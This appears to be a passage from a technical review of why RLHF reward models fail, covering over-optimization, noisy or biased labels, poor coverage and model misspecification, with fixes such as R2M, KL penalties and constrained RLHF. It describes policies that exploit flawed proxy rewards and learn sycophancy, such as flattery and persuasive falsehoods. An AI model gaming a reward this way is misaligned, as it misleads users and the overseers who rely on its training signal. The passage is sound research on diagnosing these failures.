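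Labelling the policy's own answers can also miss the problem, because judges may never see the best answer if the policy almost never gives it. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) considers a reward model that underrates some good answers, so training drives the policy away from them. It proposes collecting labels on a sample reweighted to include more of the answers that tuning has made rare. So if relabelling the policy's usual answers doesn't help, poor coverage could still be the cause.

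### A reward model that changes with the policy

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update the reward model during training without new human labels. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model the policy's internal states for each answer as an extra input. At each step, R2M takes a group of answers to the same prompt and treats the highest-scoring one as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. It trains the scoring layer and the component that processes the policy's states on these pairs. A second loss term encourages scores that make some answers stand out from their group.

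The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the resulting Llama 3 8B models to a fixed opponent on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark. All runs used RLOO.

| Reward model | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed | 30.2% |
| Trained further on UltraFeedback comparisons, then fixed | 32.2% |
| Scoring layer updated, without the policy's states | 31.8% |
| R2M with random noise instead of the policy's states | 26.4% |
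| R2M without the loss on preferred and rejected pairs | 35.7% |
| R2M | 38.2% |

R2M received no new human labels, so it can't have corrected a bias in the existing ones. If the reward model overrates flattery, the update treats the flattering answer as the preferred one and reinforces the mistake. Replacing the policy's states with noise removed the benefit, so those states evidently carried useful information. The reward model's accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons also rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. These results fit model misspecification, in that the original reward model lacked useful inputs.

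R2M may also have helped by widening the gaps between the reward model's scores. When the loss on preferred and rejected pairs was removed, the reward model trained only on a term that makes some scores stand out. That term contains no information about what people prefer, yet R2M still gained 5.5 of the full method's 8 points. Razin and colleagues found that a policy can learn faster from a reward model with larger gaps between scores. If that happened here, part of R2M's benefit was a reduction in optimization error. The accuracy test can't show whether R2M improved coverage, because it used answers from the dataset instead of the policy's latest ones. Testing that would require collecting human judgments of the latest answers and comparing them with the reward model's scores before and after the update.

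### Weaker optimization

KL penalties, early stopping and limits on the reward all prevent the policy from fully exploiting its proxy, so their success is weak evidence about why the proxy is wrong. In Coste and colleagues' PPO runs, a single reward model needed a KL weight of 0.2 to avoid over-optimization, and that weight considerably reduced the final gold reward. With either of the cautious ensemble rules, a weight of 0.01 was enough and did not notably reduce the gold reward. The stronger penalty had been compensating for errors that the ensembles partly removed.

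Early stopping gives similarly indirect evidence. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports a human evaluation in which ordinary PPO had improved the policy after 79 steps but made it much worse by step 158, while the proxy reward kept rising. Stopping at step 79 would have avoided the decline, but the paper's own method, which penalizes answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, kept improving the policy up to step 158. The reward model's errors on unfamiliar answers are therefore a likelier cause of the decline than long training itself.

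If stopping early helps, the reward is wrong or training has become unstable. To choose when to stop, developers need a measure that doesn't share the proxy's errors. In Barla and colleagues' DPO runs, the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out comparisons did not have the best win rate, and higher losses often accompanied better answers.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, hold each part of a combined reward at its own limit. They first find each part's "proxy point", the score beyond which the true evaluation starts to fall. During training, the weight on each part rises when the policy scores below this point and falls, sometimes below zero, when it scores above. The rest of the training objective penalizes distance from the reference policy.

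They tested this on GPT-2 in a dialogue task with two proxies. One measured how closely an answer's words matched a reference answer, and the other measured whether the two answers had the same intent, such as asking or informing. An average of other automatic measures of quality and variety served as the true evaluation. Two versions of the method beat PPO, although PPO had the same number of preliminary runs to tune its weights. The version that held both proxies at their limits was also more stable than PPO when training lasted three times as long. Raising or lowering the limits by 10% gave worse results. The best limits for the two proxies together also differed from the best limits for each alone, so developers can't find them separately.

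This trial shows that an optimization fix can work on a different kind of error. The word-matching proxy is a fixed formula, not learned from human comparisons, so its errors can't come from a limited sample of them. The error was misspecification, because the formula was a poor target beyond a certain point. Limiting optimization reduced the damage without improving the target.

### Better labels and larger models

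If the judges are at fault, training on labels from better-informed judges should produce a better policy from the same pairs. Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers, for example, couldn't look anything up. Giving them a search engine, or a written criticism of each answer, would show whether they still chose persuasive falsehoods. Retraining on their new labels would then show how much of the policy's sycophancy came from the original labels.

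Experts may also be more *consistent* than ordinary judges, which reduces estimation error even if the ordinary judges have no bias. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), researchers trained one reward model on clean labels and another after randomly reversing 30% of them. The policies trained against these models had win rates of 74.3% and 48.7%, and the gold score fell late in training only with the noisy labels. But random reversals don't change which answer wins more often. If judges prefer an answer with probability p, the recorded labels favour it with probability

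0.3 + 0.4p

A 73% preference becomes 59%, which shrinks the score gap from 1 to about 0.37 but keeps its direction. Measuring this smaller gap with the same relative precision takes about six times as many comparisons, so much of the harm from such labels could be estimation error. To separate the effect of experts' better judgement from that of their greater consistency, developers could compare expert labels with the majority choice of several ordinary judges, which removes random mistakes but keeps any bias the judges share.

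Software can also look for bad labels. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates how likely each label is to be correct and gives doubtful ones less weight. In one example, the prompt asked for a single number from 1 to 14 to identify a topic. The answer labelled as rejected gave the right number with a short explanation, while the one labelled as preferred was worse. RE-PO gave this label a weight of 0.037. Such a method can catch labels that conflict with the rest of the data, but if most judges favour answers that agree with the user, the few who reward a correction will look unreliable.

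Larger reward models and richer preference models should reduce model misspecification. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, reward model accuracy on summaries rose from 65.8% with 220 million parameters to 71.4% with 3 billion. But the largest models still overrated the answers they had selected, compared with the scores from models with different pretraining. In Coste and colleagues' trial, the cautious ensemble rules still helped when the reward model was about as large as the policy. These results suggest that the larger models still had estimation error. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, greater capacity may explain only part of the benefit of size.

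A fairer test would change only the preference model, train both versions on the same comparisons, and repeat this with increasing amounts of data. A richer model has more to estimate, so with little data it may do worse even if the Bradley-Terry formula is wrong. If the formula is the problem, the richer model's advantage should remain when comparisons are plentiful. The same test would help show whether AuxDPO, the repair for misspecified DPO, corrects the misspecification or whether its extra variables absorb noise.

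### When a fix works for another reason

A KL penalty limits the damage from every error in the reward, so an improvement from using one doesn't show which error was present. In the worked example of the three-way split, halving the policy's tilt raised its value by 0.117 when only the labels were wrong, and by 0.250 when only the estimates were wrong. Improvements from Shapira and colleagues' agreement penalty are ambiguous in the same way, as are those from some remedies for mode collapse, which change both the training process and its optimum.

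New labels can change quality, quantity and coverage together. A developer who pays experts to compare the tuned policy's answers, and adds the results to the old dataset, has changed all three. Separate runs can tell them apart:

- the original judges label more pairs from the original mix, which tests quantity;
- the original judges label the same number of the policy's own answers, which tests coverage when compared with the run for quantity;
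- experts relabel the original pairs, which tests quality.

The table applies the same principle to the other fixes. In each row, "gain" means an increase in true or gold reward.

| Fix | Error it acts on | Result that would confirm the diagnosis | Result that would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward-model ensemble | Estimation error that differs between members | A gain that shrinks as comparisons increase | No gain, although members disagree about the policy's answers |
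| PEPO and other pessimistic methods | Estimation error on rarely compared answers | Fewer bad answers of the kinds that judges rarely compared | The remaining bad answers are ones that judges compared often |
| VRPO | Estimation error, often made worse by a wrong preference model | A gain that shrinks roughly as 1/n | A gain that stays the same as n grows |
| New labels on the policy's answers | Poor coverage | A larger gain than from equally many labels on the original mix | The same gain from labels on the original mix |
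| R2M | A reward model that no longer fits the policy's answers | Updated scores match people's choices on new answers better | The same gain from sharper scores alone |
| KL penalty, early stopping or reward limits | Harm from strong optimization, whatever its source | For optimization error: the exact optimum for the same reward is better than the fully trained policy | The exact optimum is just as bad |
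| Expert or assisted labels | Label misspecification | A gain from relabelling the same pairs, but none from more of the old labels | The same gain from a majority vote of the original judges |
| Larger reward model or richer preference model | Model misspecification | A gain that remains with plentiful data | The smaller or simpler model catches up as data increase |

Even a well-controlled trial can give a false negative when errors offset each other. In the worked example, a developer who corrected only the labels would have seen the policy get slightly worse and concluded that the old labels were harmless. With unlimited comparisons and the same early stop, correcting the labels would have raised the value from 0.303 to 0.422. Testing fixes together can therefore reveal a cause that testing them one at a time would miss.
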